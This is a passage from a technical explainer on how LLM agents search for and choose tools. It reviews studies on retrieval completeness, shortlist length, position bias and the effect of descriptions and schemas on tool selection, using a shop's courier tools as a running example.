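OpenAI has a similar feature, and also lets the application run the search when the available tools depend on the project or customer. According to *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (2026), OpenAI tested tool search on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected and found that it used 47% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* claims that tool search improves tool selection in real deployments, but this test shows only that accuracy didn't fall.

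Arcade's later results also show savings without better performance. Partee and colleagues gave agents the same 100 tools either as a full list or through Arcade's search. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed 276 of 327 sessions with search and 273 with the list. Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, completed 74 of 81 with search and 76 with the list. Arcade sells the search, so it had no reason to understate the benefit. Search may have made little difference to completion because the newer models in these tests, gpt-5.6-luna and Sonnet 5, already cope well with 100 tools.

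Search lowered the total bill by 13.6%, but the saving depended on how often the agent searched, because each search adds a turn that sends the conversation to the model again. Codex workflows with one search used a median of 28% less input than with the full list, while those with three searches used 32% more. Partee and colleagues estimate that a full list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools. Arcade's customers give an agent its tools through a gateway, and the median gateway starts with 30 tools, so a typical agent would save little from search.

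### Requests that need several tools

Many requests need more than one tool, and a missing tool can make the whole task fail. If a search finds each needed tool 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all the tools for a six-tool request only 53% of the time.

Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, compared search methods on two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and half of its 345 requests need six or more of its 456 functions. MCP-Bench has 103 tasks and 257 tools from real MCP servers. These are the shares of requests for which the top 16 results included every needed tool:

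| Search method | AppWorld | MCP-Bench | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 12.6% | No model calls or training |
| Embeddings | 2.0% | 27.2% | No model calls or extra training |
| A model splits the request, then embeddings | 3.5% | 35.9% | One model call |
| AnyTool, in which models browse tools by app or server | 30.1% | 39.8% | 31 to 38 model calls and about five minutes |
| COLT, a trained search system | 32.8% | 58.3% | 75 to 90 labelled requests for training |

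AnyTool usually found the function named in the request but missed the functions that supply its inputs. For example, an agent might find the tool for editing a record but not the one for looking up the record's ID. In Arcade's own toolkits, 504 of 1,181 tools have this kind of dependency, needing an identifier that only an earlier call can provide. A developer can name the lookup tool in the editing tool's description, so that an agent that finds the editing tool can then search for the lookup tool.

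Zhang then gave an agent COLT's top 16 functions for each of 60 AppWorld tasks. The agent completed all 21 tasks for which the list included every function it needed, but only 2 of the 39 for which the list was incomplete. When given exactly the functions it needed, it completed 26 of those 39. Incomplete lists therefore seem to have caused most of the failures, although the agent failed the other 13 tasks even with the right functions.

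An agent that can search again may recover from an incomplete list. In Arcade's tests, the first search found every required tool in 304 of 327 Codex sessions. In the rest, it missed 24 required calls. Ten of the missing tools turned up later, when the agent searched for a part of the task it hadn't mentioned at first, and 13 never turned up. Partee and colleagues count only one of the 24 as a ranking error and mostly blame how the agent split up the task. Ranking was easier here than in a large catalogue because there were only 100 tools. On ToolRet, a benchmark with 44,453 tools, Arcade's system put every needed tool in the top ten for 45.2% of requests, compared with 28.8% for BM25.

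### How long the shortlist should be

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool, but partly by luck. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, introduced a measure that discounts this luck, called Bits-over-Random:

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is the share of requests for which the shortlist contains a suitable tool. P_rand is the expected share for a random shortlist of the same length. If exactly one of N tools is suitable and the shortlist holds K tools, P_rand is K/N. If R tools are suitable, it is 1 − C(N−R, K)/C(N, K), where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K tools from N.

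A random shortlist of five of the shop's 200 tools has a 2.5% chance of including the right one. A search whose shortlist of five includes it 80% of the time does 32 times better than chance, a gain of 5 bits. A shortlist of 100 tools that always includes the right one does only twice as well as chance, a gain of 1 bit. Doubling the shortlist's length reduces the gain by 1 bit if the success rate stays the same.

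The discount is much larger when many tools are suitable. If 10 of 58 tools are suitable, a random shortlist of 20 includes at least one of them 99% of the time, so even a perfect search scores almost zero.

Bits-over-Random measures how selective a search is, not how useful it is. A suitable tool works just as well for the customer if it made the shortlist by luck. Showing the agent all 200 tools scores zero, even though the agent might handle every request. The version used in these studies also counts a shortlist as successful if it has at least one suitable tool, so it wouldn't detect the incomplete sets that Zhang found.

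Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, used the measure to train a small program that sets the length of the shortlist for each request. The program reads down the ranking one tool at a time and decides whether to stop. In training it earned a reward if the list contained the right tool, and a larger one if the list was short. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose one tool from each shortlist, for 120 requests and a catalogue of 370 functions:

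| Shortlist | Average length | Right tool shown | Right tool chosen, when shown | Right tool chosen, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five | 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Always one | 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

The comparison of 93.1% with 87.1% makes adaptive lists look better than they are, because it excludes requests where the list left out the right tool, which happened more often with adaptive lists. Over all requests, lists of five tools did better, but by only two requests out of 120.

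The problem is clearest for the 23 requests whose right tool ranked between second and fifth. Claude chose correctly 76.8% of the time when an adaptive list included the right tool, compared with 60.9% when it was given five tools. But the adaptive lists included the right tool for only 62.3% of these requests, so Claude chose correctly for only about 48% of them. Across all requests, the adaptive lists achieved nearly the same accuracy as the five-tool lists with fewer than half as many tools.

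Adaptive lists can also include a tool like `open_claim`. On ToolBench, another benchmark, they included 16.7% of the right tools that ranked sixth to twentieth, all of which a fixed list of five leaves out. However, they missed about a quarter of those ranked second to fifth and included slightly fewer of the right tools overall, 61.9% compared with 64.7% for the fixed five. Always showing 20 tools raised this to 77.3%. For a developer who can spare the tokens, a longer fixed list is a simpler way to avoid hiding the right tool, although it gives the model more tools to confuse.

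### Training a model to search

In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to search a catalogue of about 16,000 tools over several turns and then select the ones a request needs. Each search returned five tools. In the first part of training, a model could search only one category at a time, so the results were similar and it had to learn the differences between them. It received a reward when a search found a needed tool for the first time, and a larger one if its other attempts at the same request had missed that tool. To avoid rewarding guesses, the final selection earned a reward only if the searches had found every needed tool.

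Training raised the F1 score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.098 to 0.513 by improving its final selection of tools. Before training, the model's searches found 72.4% of the needed tools, but its final selections included only 11.0%. After training, its searches found 68.0% and its final selections included 51.1%.

The gain was large partly because this model started with a low score. Qwen3-4B, a smaller but newer model, improved from 0.408 to 0.531. Large general models still did better without the special training, with 0.569 for GPT-5.5 and 0.560 for Claude Opus 4.7. All these scores may somewhat understate how well the models choose tools, because the benchmark compares each selection with a fixed answer and a catalogue of this size has many tools with overlapping functions. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) argues that search systems look worse than they are when a benchmark accepts only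 one of several correct tools.

### When the agent finds the right tool but doesn't use it

A similar gap between finding and choosing appears in much stronger models. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. Each task needed at least five different tool calls. Agents could search for tools by the information they had, the information they needed or both, and every tool they found remained available. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 51.9%.

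The researchers examined calls in failed runs that produced nothing useful for the answer. Before 78.0% of these calls, the agent had already found a tool that would have made progress. Most of the unhelpful calls (74.1%) used tools from recent searches, while in 44.7% of cases the useful tool came from more than two searches earlier. Some preference for recent tools is natural, because an agent usually searches for what it plans to use next. Forgetting can't explain all the failures, because after an agent had gone wrong, a useful tool reappeared in its recent results in 42.5% of cases, and the agent still often ignored it.

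Searching more didn't solve this. Gemini 3.5 Flash searched about ten times for every tool call, far more than any other model, and completed only 52.2% of the tasks. Agents did better when a larger share of their searches started from the information they wanted, although this is a correlation across only ten models.

In a harder version of the test, the researchers replaced some needed tools with faulty ones. Agents rarely called a replacement whose function was only related to the one they needed, which suggests that they read the documentation well enough to reject it. They had more trouble with tools that returned a wrong value without an error message, and in 42.2% of these cases they used the value in a later call.

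Other systems may have more trouble finding tools than PlanBench-XL, whose own search system matches requests to tools' inputs and outputs and may be more reliable than a search through ordinary documentation. Partee and colleagues cite a test with 527 tools on live servers in which search errors caused nearly half of all failures. A developer can tell whether an agent has trouble finding the right tool or choosing it by recording the tools it saw as well as the one it called. If the right tool never appeared, the search or the tool's description needs work. If it appeared and the agent didn't call it, a longer shortlist is unlikely to help.

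### How the search can add to bias

A tool's documentation affects both whether the search shortlists it and whether the model then picks it. Suppose the shop has two equivalent tools for booking a courier, and the search includes the first in every shortlist but the second in only half. Even if the model picks each equally often when it sees both, the first tool gets 75% of the calls. A test that always shows the model both tools would find no bias.

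Such differences can come from wording alone, as with `open_claim`, or from where the wording appears. *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (2026) found that some fields of a tool's documentation affect whether a search finds it much more than others. Improving some tools' entries can also disadvantage other tools. In *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026), adding examples of past use to the search index made the search less likely to return tools without any. A new tool could therefore remain hidden because agents have never used it.

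The two steps can also reinforce each other. A search normally lists the best match first, and if the model prefers tools near the top of the list, a preference *BiasBusters* measured, that tool gets a second advantage. To separate the two effects, the shop should record how often each courier tool appears in a shortlist, its position there, and how often the model picks it when both courier tools are listed.

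## Measuring bias between tools that do the same job

To test whether an agent is biased towards one of the shop's courier tools, the shop has to bypass the search and give the model equivalent tools directly. *BiasBusters* did this with seven models, and a developer can use the same method on a single agent.

### When a preference counts as bias

*BiasBusters* counts a preference as tool-selection bias only if it is systematic and unrelated to a tool's relevance or usefulness. Researchers can observe a model's choices but not its reasons, so they compared tools that could all serve the same request. If the tools are equally good, a lasting preference for one must be a bias.

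Many preferences have a good reason. Suppose the shop has five courier tools, and the documentation lists one at $4 per parcel and the others at $6. An agent is right to always book the cheapest. If the prices aren't in the prompt and the agent still favours the $4 courier, the shop is just lucky, because the agent would keep using that courier after a price rise. When the documentation does state the prices, the shop can swap the $4 price with one of the $6 prices and see whether the agent switches to the courier that is now cheapest.

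An agent usually has to learn how reliable a tool is from its results, as in Ye's scheduling test, so it is reasonable to prefer a tool that has just succeeded until it starts to fail.

The request can also give a model a reason to choose one tool over the other. Li and colleagues tested models with two email tools, only one of which had a field for copying people in. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose that tool 45% to 63% of the time and mostly took whichever tool came first. The two tools are equivalent only when nobody needs a copy, so a test of bias has to leave out requests that ask for one.

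### The test, step by step

1. Group tools that do the same job. The researchers took theirs from RapidAPI, a marketplace for APIs. They started from general tasks such as translation and weather forecasting, and used embeddings to find tools with similar documentation. GPT-4 then removed any tool that couldn't do the same task as the others, over several rounds, and the researchers checked the groups by hand.
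2. Write requests that every tool in the group can serve and that name no provider. GPT-4 wrote these too, with realistic details such as a city or a web address. When its requests leaned towards one provider, the researchers gave it neutral templates to fill in. They also read all the requests themselves.
3. Give the model a request and the list of tools, and rotate the list. With five tools, the orders are ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD, so each tool stands first once and occupies every other place once.
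4. Record which tool the model calls and where it stood in the list.
5. Do the same for every request, then repeat the whole test to see how much the results vary.

With 100 requests and five orders, one run gives 500 choices per group.

If courier A is always listed first, an agent that always picks the first tool would appear to prefer courier A. Rotating the order prevents this error, which can be large. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) tested whether coding agents prefer services affiliated with the model's own provider. The agents picked the affiliated option in 67.3% of outputs when it came first and 30.2% when it came last, so a test with one fixed order could have produced either figure.

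Rotation keeps the tools in the same sequence, so B follows A in four of the five orders. Random shuffling avoids this. The researchers tried both methods with GPT-3.5, and no tool's share changed by more than about ten percentage points, some of which may be noise. They conclude that the method of shuffling matters little. That is fair for an overall score, but it could matter for a claim about one provider, because ten points is half of the 20% share each of the five tools would get if the model chose them equally often.

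### From counts to a score

The score is the total variation distance between the observed shares and equal shares. For K tools, where tool i receives a share pᵢ of the calls, it is:

δ_tools = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|

The formula adds up the absolute differences between each share and 1/K, then halves the total because each extra call to an overused tool is also missing from another tool and would otherwise count twice. The result is the share of calls that would have to go to a different tool to make all the shares equal. The same formula applied to places in the list gives δ_places, and the combined score in *BiasBusters* is the average of the two.

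Suppose the shop's agent produces these shares:

| Courier tool | Share of calls | Difference from 20% | Place in the list | Share of calls | Difference from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40 | First | 50% | 30 |
| B | 20% | 0 | Second | 20% | 0 |
| C | 10% | 10 | Third | 10% | 10 |
| D | 5% | 15 | Fourth | 10% | 10 |
| E | 5% | 15 | Fifth | 10% | 10 |
| Total | 100% | 80 | Total | 100% | 60 |

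Half of 80 points is 40, so the score for tools is 0.40. The score for places is 0.30, and the combined score is 0.35.

The highest possible score is 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of tools or places, so the maximum is 0.8 for five tools but 0.5 for two. A 75% to 25% split between two tools scores 0.25, which is half the maximum, as is a score of 0.40 among five tools. To compare groups of different sizes, a developer should divide each score by its maximum. The researchers divided scores this way when they showed Qwen3 235B two, three or four tools from a group for sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. The bias depended more on which tools they included than on how many.

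In a small test, even an unbiased model can also get a noticeable bias score by chance. A model that picked among five tools at random would get an average bias score of about 0.04 over 500 independent choices and about 0.11 over 50. If the shop tries only ten requests in five orders, which gives 50 choices, a score of 0.10 is no evidence of bias.

### The benchmark's results

The *BiasBusters* benchmark has 10 groups of five APIs and 100 requests for each group. The models wrote a short piece of reasoning and then made at most one call. These are the average scores over all groups and three runs:

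| Model | Tools | Places | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

All the scores are far above what chance would produce. The combined scores hardly varied between runs, with standard deviations of 0.005 or less. But every run used the same tools and requests, so the small variation shows only that the test is repeatable. A different set of ten tool groups could give noticeably different scores.

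Within a group, models mostly either fixed on one provider or followed the order of the list. For geocoding, which converts addresses to coordinates, every model sent most of its calls to a single API, and some tools received up to ten times as many calls as others. Calls were spread more evenly among the tools for identifying a text's language. Where no tool stood out, the models relied more on list order.

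The combined score can't distinguish these two habits. Consider two extreme models choosing among five tools:

| Habit | Tools | Places | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks courier A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Always picks the first tool in the list | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

When the list is rotated so that each tool appears equally often in each position, a model that always picks courier A shows only provider bias, and one that always picks the first tool shows only position bias. Both models score 0.40, but shuffling the list would spread the second model's calls evenly across the tools, while the first would still always pick courier A.

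A developer should therefore read the two components separately. Qwen3 235B has the lowest combined score because the order of the tools has little effect on its choices. Its preference for particular tools is as strong as GPT-4.1 mini's, and DeepSeek's model has the weakest such preference of the seven. The researchers interpret combined scores of 0.3 to 0.4 as the share of choices that would have to change for the model to be fair. That interpretation works for each component but not for their average, because moving calls to a different tool and moving them to a different position are separate changes.

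Even the separate components can hide a preference. If a model always takes the first tool, rotating the order makes the tools' shares equal, even if the model would otherwise prefer one of them. Li and colleagues ran into this with Qwen3.7-Plus, which always chose the first of two tools for placing orders, so they couldn't tell whether it had a preference between the tools themselves. Pooling the requests can also hide a pattern. An agent that used a different courier for each of five cities would score zero if the requests covered the cities equally, although its choice for any one parcel would be entirely predictable. Running each request many times and computing the shares for each request separately would reveal the pattern.

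### Most models share the same favourites

The researchers also checked whether the models favoured the same tools, by correlating the models' selection shares across all 50 APIs. The selection patterns of GPT-4.1 mini and the Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models were broadly similar. Those of GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, the two oldest models, were less similar to the rest.

Because models tend to select the same tools, the same providers lose out almost everywhere. If the models' biases differed, a provider that one model rarely selected could make up the loss through others. Where customers pay per call, a tenfold difference in calls means a tenfold difference in revenue.

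Shared favourites could also mean that the tools in a group weren't quite equal. The grouping relied heavily on documentation, and two weather forecast services with similar descriptions may differ in accuracy, coverage or ease of use. One weather API remained underused even after the researchers applied their remedy, which picks at random among suitable tools, and they suggest that the model may have had trouble calling it correctly. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a reasonable response to differences that the grouping missed. These differences can't explain the position bias, because every tool appeared in every position equally often.

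### Measuring the effect of one difference

Total variation distance shows how uneven the choices are, but not what caused it. When two versions of a tool differ in one known way, Li and colleagues use a conditional logit model, a standard statistical method for studying choices. It gives the probability that a model picks the tool in place i as:

P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool in position i has the new text and 0 if it has the old text. The coefficient β is the effect of the new text, and γᵢ is the effect of being in position i rather than last. A β of 1.1 means that, after adjusting for position, a tool with the new text is about three times as likely to be chosen as an otherwise identical tool with the old text.

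The shop could use this method to find out whether rewriting one courier's description makes the model call that tool more often, and how the effect compares with moving the tool up the list. The method can't give a reliable estimate when a model always chooses by list order, because its choices then contain no information about the effect of the description.

### Position bias in newer models

All seven models in the benchmark date from 2023 to 2025 and have since been replaced, but newer models still show position bias. In August and September 2026, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. Given three tools for reporting software issues that differed only in name, every model except Gemini picked the first one 79% to 96% of the time. Given two tools for placing orders, again differing only in name, all five models picked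 the first one 92% to 100% of the time.

These figures come from nearly identical tools, which are rare in practice. When two email tools differed in their names, descriptions and parameters, order had less influence than the parameters on the four models with precise estimates. This fits the pattern in *BiasBusters* that models follow the order mainly when little else distinguishes the tools.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found the same thing with a simpler test that showed models two identical listings in both orders. GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano each picked the first listing about 86% of the time, 72 percentage points more often than the second. When one of the two tools didn't cover the region or language the request needed, the order had no effect on nano's choice.

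Position bias sometimes favours tools lower in the list. In an exploratory part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. But in the tests by Li and colleagues, the same model always picked the first of the two order-placing tools when they differed only in name. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the task or the prompt, so a developer has to measure it in the agent itself rather than look it up for the model. The score for places measures bias in either direction because it counts any departure from equal shares.

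Reasoning before choosing a tool may not remove the bias. Li and colleagues turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, but Wang tested o4-mini, an older reasoning model, which picked the first listing about 73 percentage points more often than the second.

The order in which tools are listed can also lead a model to choose a wrong one. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) used 2,795 requests that each had only one correct tool, and placed that tool first or tenth in the list. The accuracy of GPT-6 Luna Decisions was 80% when the correct tool came first and 67% when it came tenth. The other two models were slightly more accurate when it came tenth.

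### Limits of the benchmark

The requests in *BiasBusters* are synthetic and in English, and all the tools come from one marketplace. Real customers' requests are less tidy and often contain details that suit one provider better than another. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* found that models tend to reuse tools in longer conversations, which *BiasBusters* can't detect because each of its tests is a single request.

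The scores also depend on settings that differ between applications. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0 to 2 lowered GPT-3.5's combined score from about 0.350 to 0.285. Rewording the system prompt changed which tools GPT-3.5 favoured, sometimes drastically, but did not eliminate the bias. Among Qwen3 models, the larger ones were less biased.

A provider can change the model during a test. DeepSeek's results for some groups at first varied unusually widely between runs. The researchers had used a general model name that always points to the latest version, and one of the runs came after an unannounced update. The unusual variation disappeared when they repeated all the DeepSeek tests on a single version. A developer who measures bias should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, keep the application's own prompt and settings, and repeat the test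 after every model update.

### Is an equal split the right ideal?

An agent that spread its bookings evenly across the five couriers would get a perfect score but could be worse to run. A customer whose parcel arrives has no reason to care whether the other four couriers also get bookings. If the shop uses one courier, staff get to know how its tool fails, and customers' addresses go to one company instead of five.

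Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* that, for a given information need, a search engine should give equally relevant items equal exposure on average. By the same principle, an agent should select tools equally often over many requests if they serve those requests equally well. It may still favor a good courier over a bad one, and a single booking can't violate the principle.

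The shop can still deliberately choose one courier by naming it in the agent's instructions or removing the other tools. An equal split is most useful as a baseline for detecting preferences that nobody chose. Without the test, the shop might never notice that its agent sends most parcels with courier A because of a phrase in a tool description. Aiming for equal shares makes more sense in a marketplace, where providers of equally good tools depend on the calls for income.

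The principle is less helpful when one tool is only slightly better. Always picking that tool is best for the user, but it gives all the calls to a provider with a tiny lead. Diaz and colleagues point out that rankings can turn a small difference in relevance into a large difference in what producers earn. Here the interests of users and providers conflict, and a bias score can't resolve this because it is based on the assumption that the tools are equally good.

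## What makes a model pick one equivalent tool over another

Suppose the shop runs this test and finds that its agent sends 60% of parcels with courier A, although all five couriers offer the same service at the same price. The bias score doesn't show why. The model could be responding to courier A's description, parameter schema, name or place in the list, or to something it learned about the company in training. Researchers have tested each of these, mostly by changing one piece of text and checking whether the model's choices changed.

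### How closely the description matches the request

A customer writes, "Can someone pick up my parcel tomorrow?", and the model can use either of two courier tools that do the same job. Courier A's description is "Arranges for a driver to pick up a parcel", and courier B's is "Creates a shipment order". Courier A's description is worded more like the request, so the model may well pick that tool.

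*BiasBusters* looked for this effect by checking which of seven features went with a higher selection rate among the 50 APIs in its benchmark. Two features measured how similar the requests were to the API's own description and to the description of the package it belongs to. The others were the API's age, the length of its name and description, its number of parameters, how easy its text was to read, and how many promotional words the text contained.

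Similarity to the API's own description correlated most clearly with selection, at 0.41 for the Qwen model, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation in selection rates. The researchers could not distinguish any other feature's correlation from zero. They calculated 21 correlations, and about one in 20 would pass the usual significance test by chance, so the two that passed are suggestive rather than conclusive.

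Combining all seven features in a regression explained between 14.3% of the variation (for GPT-4.1 mini) and 38.7% (for ToolLLaMA). Seven features of pure noise would on average explain about 14% of the variation among 50 tools, so the lower figure is no evidence that the features affect selection. Random forests, a more flexible method, often predicted worse than guessing the average. The researchers call the match between request and description the strongest driver of selection, but that is true only because their other features did even worse.

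Their measure may also have understated the effect, because it averaged each API's similarity over all 100 requests in its group. If a model always picked the tool whose description was closest to the request, but the closest tool varied between requests, the averages would barely differ and the correlation would be weak. Comparing the descriptions separately for each request would be a better test.

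### Scrambled and swapped descriptions

Correlations can't show whether the text causes the preference, so the researchers also changed the text and reran the benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5. They replaced names with random strings, scrambled tool or parameter descriptions, and swapped descriptions between tools. They again used total variation distance, this time between the tools' shares before and after the change. A distance of 0.45 means the shares changed as if 45% of the calls had moved to a different tool.

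Scrambling the names and all the descriptive text had the largest effect. For Gemini, scrambling both tool and parameter descriptions moved the shares by 0.45. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description moved them by 0.42, and swapping it with the least popular tool's description moved them by 0.34. Changing names had smaller and less predictable effects, and scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the smallest effect. GPT-3.5's shares moved less overall, but tool descriptions also affected them more than names or parameter descriptions did.

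The results behind these averages differed widely between groups of tools. Swapping the two descriptions reversed the tools' popularity in one group, where the description seems to have determined the choice, but had almost no effect in another. Scrambling the favourite's description cut its share nearly to zero in one group, and a single rival took over, while in two others the calls it lost went to several tools. The shop therefore can't assume that courier A would lose its lead if its description were rewritten.

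Descriptions also can't be the whole cause of the bias, because scrambling every tool's text didn't make Gemini's choices more equal. Their distance from equal shares rose from 0.365 in the ordinary test to between 0.42 and 0.43. List order can't explain this, because every tool still appeared in each position equally often.

The researchers suggest that the models fall back on "residual, non-obvious priors". A simpler possible explanation is that the models relied on the names and types of the parameters. The researchers left these intact when they scrambled everything they could, so no other meaningful text distinguished the tools. The tests didn't isolate parameter names, but a later study did and found that they can matter a great deal.

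### Wording that promotes a tool

Tool providers have a reason to make their descriptions appealing. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* tested edits to these descriptions by offering models a tool with an edited description alongside one with the original. With the right edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the other. If every request went to one of the two, the edited tool would get more than 90% of the calls. The researchers also tested edited descriptions against each other and checked how far the patterns held across 17 models.

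A well-chosen edit can reach the tenfold figure, but not every edit should be expected to. Some edits, such as adding usage examples, give the model useful information. An edit that changes the model's choice without adding information is more clearly a source of bias.

Wang tested this by adding praise to one of two otherwise equivalent listings. The four categories of praise were superlatives, claims of popularity, expert endorsements and promises of satisfied users. A script checked that no phrase contained numbers, units or words about what the tool can do. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a favorable result afterwards.

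All four kinds of praise together raised the tool's selection rate by 44 percentage points with GPT-5.4 nano and 43 with GPT-5.4 mini. Superlatives had the largest effect of any single kind, at 31 and 39 points respectively. With nano, a superlative did about as well as a checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast. The superlative was ahead by 3.2 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

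The effect of combined praise appeared again in three kinds of task that Wang had reserved for a final check. No single category passed that check after Wang corrected for running several tests, so the ranking of the categories is uncertain. Wang also calls the results provisional until independent raters judge the phrases without knowing their categories.

An earlier, exploratory part of the same study included more models, but its promotional text was longer and contained some words about capabilities. DeepSeek-V3 picked the promotional listing 95% of the time, o4-mini 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 68%. o4-mini is a reasoning model, so reasoning before the call does not always prevent the effect. No single kind of praise changed Claude's selection rate by more than 3 points.

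Promotional words had almost no correlation with selection in the regression (0.09 to 0.13), but that may not contradict these results. The 50 APIs in the regression differed in many other ways, and a true correlation of 0.3 could easily go undetected in a sample of that size. Wang's pairs differed only in the praise, so even a modest effect would be easy to detect.

Wang also found that praise can lead a model to choose a tool that can't do the job. When the praised tool had a numeric limit too low for the request, nano chose it 51% of the time, up from 16% without praise, and mini chose it 21% of the time, up from zero. In the worst case, the request involved a 300 MB file and the two tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. Praising the 5 MB tool raised the share of times nano chose it from half to 80%. The different units may have made the limits harder to compare. Neither model ever chose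 a praised tool that didn't cover the region or language in the request.

So the shop should care about promotional wording even if its couriers are equally good today. If courier A lowered its weight limit to 10 kg, an agent that chooses it because of its description might keep booking it for 15 kg parcels.

### Changing one field at a time

Li and colleagues compared how much four fields influence selection: the server name, tool name, description and parameter schema. They were particularly interested in schemas, because real tools that do the same job often differ in little else. They found 78 different sets of parameters among tools called `send_email`, and the most common set appears in only 14.8% of the tools. About two-thirds of the tools have only a brief description, so the schema may be the main difference between them.

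The researchers chose five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, creating an issue (a report of a software problem) and creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a code base). GPT-5.6 wrote 50 requests for each task, and the researchers checked them by hand. They prepared two versions of each field, based on forms they had found among real tools. Names and schemas had a more common and a less common version. Descriptions were either one line or a longer text that explained the parameters and sometimes the results.

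In each comparison, the tools differed only in the field under test and in two random letters that kept their server names distinct. The model received a request with two, three or five tools and called one, but no tool ran. Each tool appeared in every position in the list equally often. Li and colleagues repeated these comparisons for all five tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus.

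They estimated the effects with the conditional logit model, whose coefficients are easiest to read as odds. If two tools have equal positions, the formula reduces to:

P(new text) / P(old text) = exp(β)

A coefficient of zero means even odds. A coefficient of 3.82 means odds of exp(3.82) ≈ 46 to 1, so the model would choose the tool with the preferred text over the other about 98% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini had this coefficient for the schema when it created pull requests, and 3.82 was also the median size of the clear schema effects.

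These were the results across all tasks and models when the list had three tools. An effect counts as clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The pull-request task appears twice for each model because its requests came in two formats.

| Field | Example of the two versions | Clear effects | Direction of the clear effects | Median odds when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter schema | `to` or `recipient_id` | 23 of 28 | 22 favour the common form | 46 to 1 |
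| Description | Parameters explained, or one line only | 21 of 30 | All favour the explanation | 6 to 1 |
| Server name | `email-server` or `message-server` | 19 of 29 | 17 favour the common form | 4 to 1 |
| Tool name | `send_email` or `send_gmail` | 6 of 29 | All favour the common form | 2 to 1 |

Four cases are missing from the totals because the model's choices were too one-sided for the method to produce a number. In two of these, Gemini and Qwen chose the more common schema every time. The medians also leave out every effect that wasn't clear, so the odds are higher than those of a typical edit.

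Schema edits had by far the largest effect in the table, but the edits compared were not equally drastic. `recipient_id` suggests a different kind of input from `to`, while `email-server` and `message-server` mean much the same. When Li and colleagues changed `to` to `receiver` instead, with two tools in the list, the models still picked the edited tool 35% to 51% of the time. Changing `body` to `text` left the choice almost even. The effect of a schema edit therefore ranges from very large to almost none, and an equally misleading tool name might have reduced selection as much as `recipient_id` did.

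The effect of a description also depends on the other tools in the list. In the email task, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek were more likely to choose a tool with a fuller description when only a minority of the tools had one. When most of the tools had one, it gave no clear advantage, and Gemini chose the tool with the short description more often. With three tools, Gemini's odds were about 33 to 1 for the tool with the only full description and about 6 to 1 for the tool with the only short one. Gemini may have been choosing whichever description stood out. A provider who improves a description could therefore lose the benefit once competitors do the same.

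### When a preference for one schema makes sense

Some of the largest schema effects look like sound judgement. In the issue task, one schema listed separate fields for the owner, the repository (the store of code the issue concerns), the title and the text. The other accepted a single object called `params_dict` and didn't specify what to put in it, and neither tool's description explained this. All five models chose tools with separate fields in at least 93% of trials. A careful programmer would do the same, because even if the two tools run equivalent code, calling the other one would involve guessing the field names.

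The order task is a fairer test of structure because both schemas listed the same three inputs, and one grouped them in an object. With two tools to choose from, GPT picked the ungrouped version 97% of the time and Claude 76%. Gemini picked it only 44% of the time, but preferred it when the list had three tools. DeepSeek showed no clear preference with three tools. Models thus seem to prefer separate fields somewhat even when the inputs are the same, but less consistently than the issue task suggests.

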